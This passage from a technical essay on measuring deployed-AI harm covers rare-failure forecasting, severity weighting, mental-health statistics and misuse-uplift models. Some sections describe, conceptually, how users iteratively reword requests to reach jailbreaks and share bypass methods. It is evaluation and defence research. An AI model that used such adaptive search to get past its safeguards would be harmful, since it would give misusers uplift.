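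Selecting too much traffic does less damage than selecting too little. If the classifier selects 2% of the traffic, including all the dangerous messages, the relative error rises only from about 20% to 24%. An assessor should therefore err toward making the risky part too large. The assessor should also always sample the rest, because otherwise no run could reveal the dangerous messages the classifier missed.

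Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for future versions of their replay. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could help outside auditors find the risky stratum. The method estimates the probability of a behaviour and maps the prompts that lead to its most severe forms, without access to the model's internals.

### Extrapolating from near misses

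In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method for forecasting failures that haven't appeared in an evaluation. A model that refuses two requests every time in a small test might still have a one-in-a-hundred chance of answering the first and a one-in-a-billion chance of answering the second. The method measures these probabilities and extends their trend to a larger number of requests.

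Jones and colleagues define three quantities:

- The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour. This is the conditional rate for a single context.
- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one bad response when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

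They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so extending a line of scores cannot give a probability above 1.

Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. In k independent draws, the probability that no query scores above ψ is (1 − S(ψ))^k, which is close to exp(−k × S(ψ)) when S is small. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the same probability is

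exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ) / β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. Equating the two expressions gives k × S(ψ) = exp(−(ψ − μ) / β), and taking logarithms gives:

log S(ψ) = −ψ/β + μ/β − log k

This is a straight line in ψ. Call its slope a and its intercept b. The score that one query in n exceeds, Q(n), satisfies S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = a × Q(n) + b, and therefore:

**Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a**

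Jones and colleagues print log n − b here, which doesn't follow from their previous line and is probably a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign. The score converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

As an example, suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a slope of −5.68 and an intercept of −19.5. (The actual method fits the line to the ten highest scores.)

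| Number of queries | Probability that one query in this many exceeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

With the misprinted sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6% instead of 1.7%.

An assessor who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 evaluation queries would have only about a 1 in 750 chance of seeing a failure. But the fitted line implies about 0.13 expected failures in 100,000 queries, which gives an aggregate risk of about 12%. That is about seven times the worst-query risk, because the small probabilities of many queries add up. The formula for expected harm also uses the 0.13 figure.

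### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They then compared the results with those of a log-normal fit, which models all the queries' scores as a bell curve and extends its upper end. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

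| | Straight-line fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in the share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell beforehand whether its forecast will be one of these large misses.

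The straight-line forecasts were more often too high than too low, which is the safer direction for a severe harm. Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this tendency to the method's assumption that about one query in M + 1 exceeds the highest of M evaluation scores. On average, the logarithm of the true share is lower than the logarithm of 1/(M + 1), so the fitted line tends to give forecasts that are too high, even when the tail is straight.

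These are early results on Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot, but it would double the longest distance they tested.

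Most of the tests also used a substitute for harm, the model's probability of giving one particular sentence as its answer, because sampling enough responses would have taken a lot of compute. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so this probability understates the risk. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but a few hundred responses can't measure probabilities much below one in a hundred, so this test provides little evidence about the rarest failures. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues suggest, could give better measurements. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another method that could do so, and proposes using its results as inputs to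 the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the forecast on real WildChat prompts labeled as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the evaluation set.

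They trace such errors to two assumptions: that the line stays straight beyond the evaluation scores, and that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. Suppose that one query in 10,000 contains an unusual jailbreak. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the evaluation contains none, the line describes only the other queries, and fitting it more carefully won't reveal the jailbreak. The same problem arises when the classifier misses a risky part. An assessor who knows about the jailbreak can sample those queries separately and fit a line to them alone.

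Schwarzer and Niekum instead suggest training the model so that the simple forecast becomes accurate. In a game where users try to extract a password, this training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters. The training could also teach a model to lower its score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the result with other measurements.

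Angell and colleagues took a simpler approach with their 7,725 reworded requests. They used the 30% in the evaluation set to predict the chance that at least one of n queries from the other 70% would have a harm probability above a threshold τ:

1 − F(τ)^n

Here F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the threshold. The predictions matched the results well for several thresholds. The test also improves on the earlier one by estimating the probability of any harmful response, rather than that of one fixed sentence.

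However, Angell and colleagues took F directly from the evaluation set and did not fit a curve to its tail. If no evaluation query exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however large n is. The test therefore doesn't show that anyone can forecast failures worse than those already measured. The deployment queries were also similar to the evaluation queries. Each original request had 25 rewordings, so a random split puts some rewordings of almost every request in both sets. Splitting the data by original request would have been a harder test.

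All these forecasts assume that risk rises gradually towards failure. A model that misbehaves only under some condition missing from the evaluation may show no near misses. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such risks from the model's internal structure. In its example, a catastrophe requires an action to be extreme in 20 ways at once, each corresponding to an internal feature that is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a rate of 10^(−40) without an observed failure. But if a single cause activates all 20 together, the rate could be as high as one in 100. The centre acknowledges that its methods have not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

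### When queries are not independent draws

Jones et al. and Angell et al. assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and also that each query is an independent draw. They need independence to multiply probabilities across queries, or to assume that 100,000 queries will reach the one-in-100,000 level. Real users repeat queries and learn from the answers, so their queries are not independent.

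The forecast of worst-query risk is too high when people repeat queries. Suppose the 100,000 queries in the earlier example are really 1,000 different ones, each sent 100 times. The worst query is then the worst of only 1,000, so its probability of failure is typically 0.01% instead of 1.7%. The expected number of failures is still 0.13, because repeating every query equally doesn't change the average failure rate.

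But people are more likely to repeat a query that works. If someone finds the query with the 1.7% probability and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 81%. If that person posts it online and 1,000 others each send it once, we should expect about 17 harmful responses, compared with the forecast of 0.13 for all 100,000 queries.

Users who adapt can also reach dangerous queries much faster than random draws would. Suppose a user writes ten versions of a request, keeps the one that came closest to getting an answer, and writes ten variations of that. If the best version in each round lands in the top tenth of the queries above the previous best, the user reaches the one-in-100,000 level in five rounds, or 50 messages. This is an idealised case, since users often can't tell from a refusal how close a request came. But ordinary rewording changed many of Angell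 and colleagues' measured rates by several orders of magnitude, so a user has plenty of room to improve. The Alignment Research Center adds that users may put more resources into this search than the developer's testers did.

The number of messages is the wrong measure of exposure for determined users who adapt their queries as they go. A forecast for 50 random queries would be far too low for such a user, and raising the number of queries, n, to cover everyone's traffic wouldn't show what that user can find. The developer would need to test with people or programs that adapt in the same way, and count each whole attempt, rather than each message, as one draw.

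Jones and colleagues point out that a developer can refresh the forecast during deployment with current queries, which makes it less vulnerable to changes in use. The highest elicitation probability so far would serve as a warning, and the fitted line would show how long the deployment can continue at low risk. In the example, the worst-query risk reaches 1% after about 51,000 queries. At 10,000 relevant queries a day, the developer would have about five days to act.

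This works well for gradual changes, but less well when a successful wording spreads within hours. A random sample can also miss the users who are adapting. If they send one message in 10,000, a daily sample of 1,000 messages will contain none of theirs on about 90% of days. The developer could use stratified sampling here too, taking more of each day's queries from users who have just received several refusals in a row.

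## Turning counts of outputs into harm

A harmful output doesn't always lead to harm. Someone who gets bad medical advice may ignore it, or might have made the same mistake without it. To turn a count of outputs into a figure for harm, an assessor has to estimate what happens after the model responds.

### The steps between an output and a harm

The damage from a bad output depends on whether the user acts on it, how many people the action affects, how badly it affects each of them, and how much of this would have happened without the model. The severity weight in the original formula has to cover all of these at once. Written out, it is:

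**severity weight = probability of action × people affected × damage per person × share due to the model**

Suppose a model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. If 60% of users follow the advice, each of them suffers 10 units of damage and harms no one else, and half of them would have taken the wrong dose anyway, the weight is 0.6 × 1 × 10 × 0.5 = 3. Now suppose a model writes a fraudulent email. If users send 20% of such emails, each goes to 500 people and does 0.1 units of damage per recipient on average, and 30% of the damage is due to the model, the weight is 0.2 × 500 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3. The two outputs are equally harmful on average, but a spam filter would reduce only the harm from the email.

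Some outputs, such as insults, do harm as soon as someone reads them, so their probability of action is 1. Multiplying averages can give the wrong result here, as it can for use and rates. If the people most likely to follow bad advice are also the most vulnerable, the product is too low. If an assessor asks experts how bad a response is, their answers may already allow for the chance that users ignore it, and multiplying by the probability of action would then count that chance twice.

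### What researchers have measured

The best evidence is on whether users act on the model's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

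People may not follow harmful advice as often as other advice. The trial couldn't measure how often they follow it, because a filter removed harmful responses before participants could see them. Reviewers later judged that 0.09% of the model's responses were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one without the filter.

The trial found no lasting difference in well-being between people who got advice and people who talked about hobbies, which is reassuring about ordinary advice. But each participant had only one conversation, and a serious harm to one person in 1,000 would have produced only about two cases, too few to move an average. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions and found that personalising a chatbot didn't change their confidence in their own abilities. Luettgau's team had found that personalisation made people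 slightly more likely to follow advice, so it may change what people do without changing a given outcome.

There is much less evidence on how many people a bad output affects. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied cases from the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,200 incidents. Hoffmann calls the events between a system's deployment and the resulting damage the "chain of harm", and counts a case only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. The database shows how harms happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen, because it depends on journalists, who prefer striking cases, and misses harms that build up without a distinct incident, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships.

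The share of harm due to the model depends on what we compare its response with. *Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, measures harm as how far a person's well-being falls below a reference level, which is the lower of a default level and the level they would have had under the alternative. Suppose that a person in crisis has a well-being of 0.4, a good response would raise it to 0.7, and the model's vague response leaves it at 0.4. The harm is zero if the default is having no chatbot, and 0.3 if the default is the response a competent service should give. An assessor therefore has to choose a default and report it.

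Randomising access to a chatbot is the most direct way to compare having one with having none. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports such an experiment with medical patients. Those with access were less satisfied overall and said they were less likely to comply with medical advice. Complying less could be harmful if the doctors were right, or useful if they were prescribing too much. The paper doesn't report whether patients were better or worse off overall, so even with a measured outcome, it can be unclear whether the severity weight should be positive or negative.

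### How much the weights matter

In the first worked example, the four kinds of use produced 5, 45, 49 and 10 harmful outputs a day. Suppose that the severity weights are 1, 2, 20 and 100:

| Kind of use | Harmful outputs a day | Severity weight | Harm a day | Share of outputs | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5% | 0.2% |
| Advice | 45 | 2 | 90 | 41% | 4% |
| Emotional support | 49 | 20 | 980 | 45% | 47% |
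| Harmful requests | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 48% |
| Total | 109 | | 2,075 | 100% | 100% |

Harmful requests account for 9% of the outputs but 48% of the harm. The weights also change which safeguard is more useful. By count alone, training that halves the rate on emotional support is about five times as useful as a filter that halves the rate on harmful requests. With these weights, the training prevents 490 units of harm a day and the filter prevents 500.

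The weights can also reverse a comparison between models. Compared with the original model, the rival from the first section had half the rate on harmful requests and twice the rate on advice. The next table varies only the weight on harmful requests.

| Weight on harmful requests | Harm from the original model | Share from harmful requests | Harm from the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,175 | 9% | 1,215 |
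| 100 | 2,075 | 48% | 1,665 |
| 1,000 | 11,075 | 90% | 6,165 |

With enough samples, an assessor can measure a rate to within 10%, but more samples won't settle a disagreement over whether a harm weight should be 10 or 1,000.

### Who sets the weights

A developer that sets its own weights has a stake in the result, so outsiders should at least be able to substitute their own. Professionals can help assess harms they know from their work. Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors write the criteria for a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). But such a scale only ranks responses, so one response at level 4 isn't necessarily as bad as four at level 1. If the worst advice can kill someone, using the levels as weights would greatly understate its harm.

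In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged whether responses to people in distress were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They would presumably agree less often on the harder question of how many times worse one response is than another.

Averaging the experts' weights hides this disagreement. If one expert chooses 10 and another 1,000, the average is 505, which neither of them believes. It is better to publish the unweighted counts, the total under each set of weights, and the point at which the decision changes. In the example, the rival is the better choice if a response to a harmful request is more than nine times as bad as a piece of bad advice. Two people who disagree about the exact weights may still agree on whether it is more than nine times as bad.

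### Many small harms against one large one

Adding up weighted outputs assumes that enough small harms can equal a large one. With the weights above, 100 pieces of bad code count as much as one harmful response to a dangerous request. Beckers and colleagues point out that a simple sum also counts a unit of harm the same no matter who suffers it, and ignores whether the harm falls mostly on an already disadvantaged group.

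The case for adding up small losses across people is that the losses are real. If a model wastes five minutes for each of 10 million people, they lose about 95 years in total, and a method that ignored this would give the developer no reason to fix the problem. The case against is that none of those people has a complaint nearly as serious as that of someone who dies. Many people would refuse to accept a death to save everyone else five minutes, however many others there were.

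Refusing to add harms together also creates a problem, because it requires a line between small and large harms. Any number of harms just below the line would then count for less than a single harm just above it, even though each is almost as bad.

A reasonable compromise is to add up harms of similar seriousness and report deaths and other irreversible harms separately, with their own limit, much as RADE does with its budget for severe harm. This leaves the philosophical question open, but it prevents an improvement in coding from offsetting a death unless someone has decided that it should.

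### When the harm falls on a few people

The formula gives the same total whether one user receives 100 bad outputs or 100 users receive one each, but the actual harm may be very different. Suppose that a single response encouraging a delusion has a 0.01% chance of leading to a crisis, while 100 such responses to the same vulnerable person have a 10% chance. The 100 responses would then cause an average of 0.01 crises if each went to a different user, and ten times as many if they all went to one.

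Other harms are worse when the outputs are spread across many people. If a model gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine, the first response may do all the damage, and repeating it 99 times to the same person adds little. Giving that response once to each of 100 people could harm all of them.

Mental-health harms probably belong in the same category as delusions. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, which can develop even if no single message is overtly unsafe.

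Concentration also raises a question of fairness. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The expected harm is equal, but people tend to find it more troubling to single out one victim. They discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to apply a weighting function w to each person's probability of harm before adding:

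weighted harm = w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ)

The choice of weighting function w(p) determines whether a risk spread over many people counts as worse than a certain harm to one person. Suppose 100 people each face a 1% risk. With w(p) = √p, which exaggerates small probabilities, the spread-out risk counts as 100 × 0.1 = 10 and the certain harm as 1. This makes spreading the risk look worse, whereas people usually object more to singling someone out. With w(p) = p², the spread-out risk counts as only 0.01, and the certain harm still counts as 1.

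A developer can avoid choosing a function by reporting how many users received at least one, 10 or 100 bad outputs in a month. This requires linking responses to accounts, which somewhat reduces users' privacy.

### OpenAI's mental-health figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society converted this to 1.2 million people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used a later figure of 900 million users and got 1.35 million. OpenAI also reported that its updated model complied with its policies in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide.

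Multiplying 1.2 million by the remaining 9% gives 108,000, but that doesn't measure how many suicidal people ChatGPT harms each week, even though both published figures are quoted correctly.

The 9% is an error rate on deliberately difficult conversations, so, like the harassment benchmark in the first section, it can't be applied to ordinary traffic. Failures on these tests, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports, don't even fall in proportion to failures in real traffic:

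| Area | Failures on difficult tests, before and after the update | Fall on the tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For psychosis and mania, failures fell by a factor of nine on the tests but only by about three in real use, so an assessor can't estimate real failure rates by multiplying test results by a fixed number.

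The real failure rate could still be close to 9%. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, contained signs of suicidal thinking. Its later replay study found about 5 unsafe responses about self-harm per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, which would be a failure rate of about 10% on such messages. The similarity between the two rates may be a coincidence, because the model and the definitions differ and the judge's false alarms could account for some of the five.

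Even with the correct failure rate, the calculation would mix a share of users with a rate per response. A user who received five relevant responses, each with an independent 9% chance of failing, would have a 38% chance of seeing at least one failure. This mismatch could make the 108,000 too low.

A response can also break OpenAI's policy without hurting anyone, for instance by leaving out a crisis line that the user already knows. Most of the 1.2 million people presumably had suicidal thoughts before they opened ChatGPT, and some may be safer because they used it. To estimate harm, we would need to know how many people ended up worse off than they would have been without the model, and neither published figure measures that.

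Newer test results have the same limits. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models follow policy in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. That is good evidence that responses breaking policy fell from 14% to about 1% in the simulations, but it doesn't show that the number of harmed users fell by the same factor.

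### Harm in hospital records

Researchers can also start with people who came to harm and check their histories for chatbot use. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of Danish psychiatric records that found 38 patients whose illness seemed to have worsened because of chatbot use. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients, according to Fortune (2026), so the 38 were about 0.07% of the total.

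Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre. They identified 28 (0.013%) whose use of a chatbot had worsened psychosis, 17 of them in their first psychotic episode. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had brought on symptoms in only three previously healthy patients. For the 18, the harm due to the model is the worsening of their symptoms, which may be much less than the harm of the whole illness.

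Bergson and colleagues say their estimate converges with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showing possible signs of psychosis or mania. This comparison doesn't support either estimate. The 0.013% is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, and it counts people whom a chatbot apparently made worse. OpenAI's figures cover a single week and count signs of illness, whatever the cause. Similar numbers can arise by chance. For example, the Danish share is also 0.07%, although it includes eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

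Both searches probably missed patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. Of the 28 American cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and Bergson and colleagues say they can't establish causation. The records also don't show how many patients received bad responses and stayed well. Without that number, nobody can calculate the probability that a bad response leads to harm, which is needed for the severity weight. Bergson and colleagues recommend following patients over time with their chat logs, which could provide the missing number.

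### From effort to annual risk

A single harm from deliberate misuse may require many responses over weeks or months, so counting outputs is a poor starting point. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) count attempts instead. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, includes an "uplift model" that estimates how much an AI assistant adds to the annual damage from one kind of misuse by novices.

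The model needs these inputs:

- the number of serious attempts a year, and the damage from a successful one
- how long people persist before giving up
- the chance of success after a given amount of time, with no assistant and with an assistant that has no safeguards
- how many requests a person makes per day, and how much time the safeguards cost them

The estimate of how much time safeguards add comes partly from tests in which paid testers try to get past the protections while the developer records how long it takes. This extra time shifts the curve that relates time spent to the chance of success. If safeguards add two months to work that would otherwise take four, someone who persists for six months has the same chance of success as someone who worked for four months without safeguards.

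The annual risk is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) × f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success after time t, and f(t) the distribution of how long people persist. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. (For the latter, Clymer and colleagues print the success curve of the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

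Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, and half the people give up after one month and the rest after six.

| | Chance of success after one month | Chance after six months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 3% | 0.15 |

The uplift is 0.15 successes a year with the assistant minus 0.05 without it, or 0.10. If each success does 1,000 units of damage, the assistant adds 100 units a year. Most other estimates of harm leave out this subtraction, so they don't isolate the share due to the model.

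Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent. As with counts of outputs, the expected damage doesn't depend on this assumption, but the chance of at least one success does. With the safeguards, ten independent attempts have a 14% chance of producing at least one success. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 1.5%, but any success would mean that all ten succeeded.

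A larger problem is that people can share ways to bypass the safeguards, which makes misuse easier for everyone. In the example, this could raise the uplift from 0.10 to as much as 0.25. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having testers keep working after release and look for methods that others have shared. They also simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, and the developer has promised to respond within one month.

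The model also holds the number of attempts constant, which is another form of the independence assumption. If a capable assistant attracts people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, and attempts rise from 10 to 15, the uplift becomes 0.175 instead of 0.10. The simulation of failed safeguards also holds attempts constant, even though newcomers seem most likely when safeguards fail.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative. They also call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Testing can measure how much time safeguards add, but experts have to estimate the number of attempts, how persistent people are and the damage. The argument is also hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the developer may have no time to respond.
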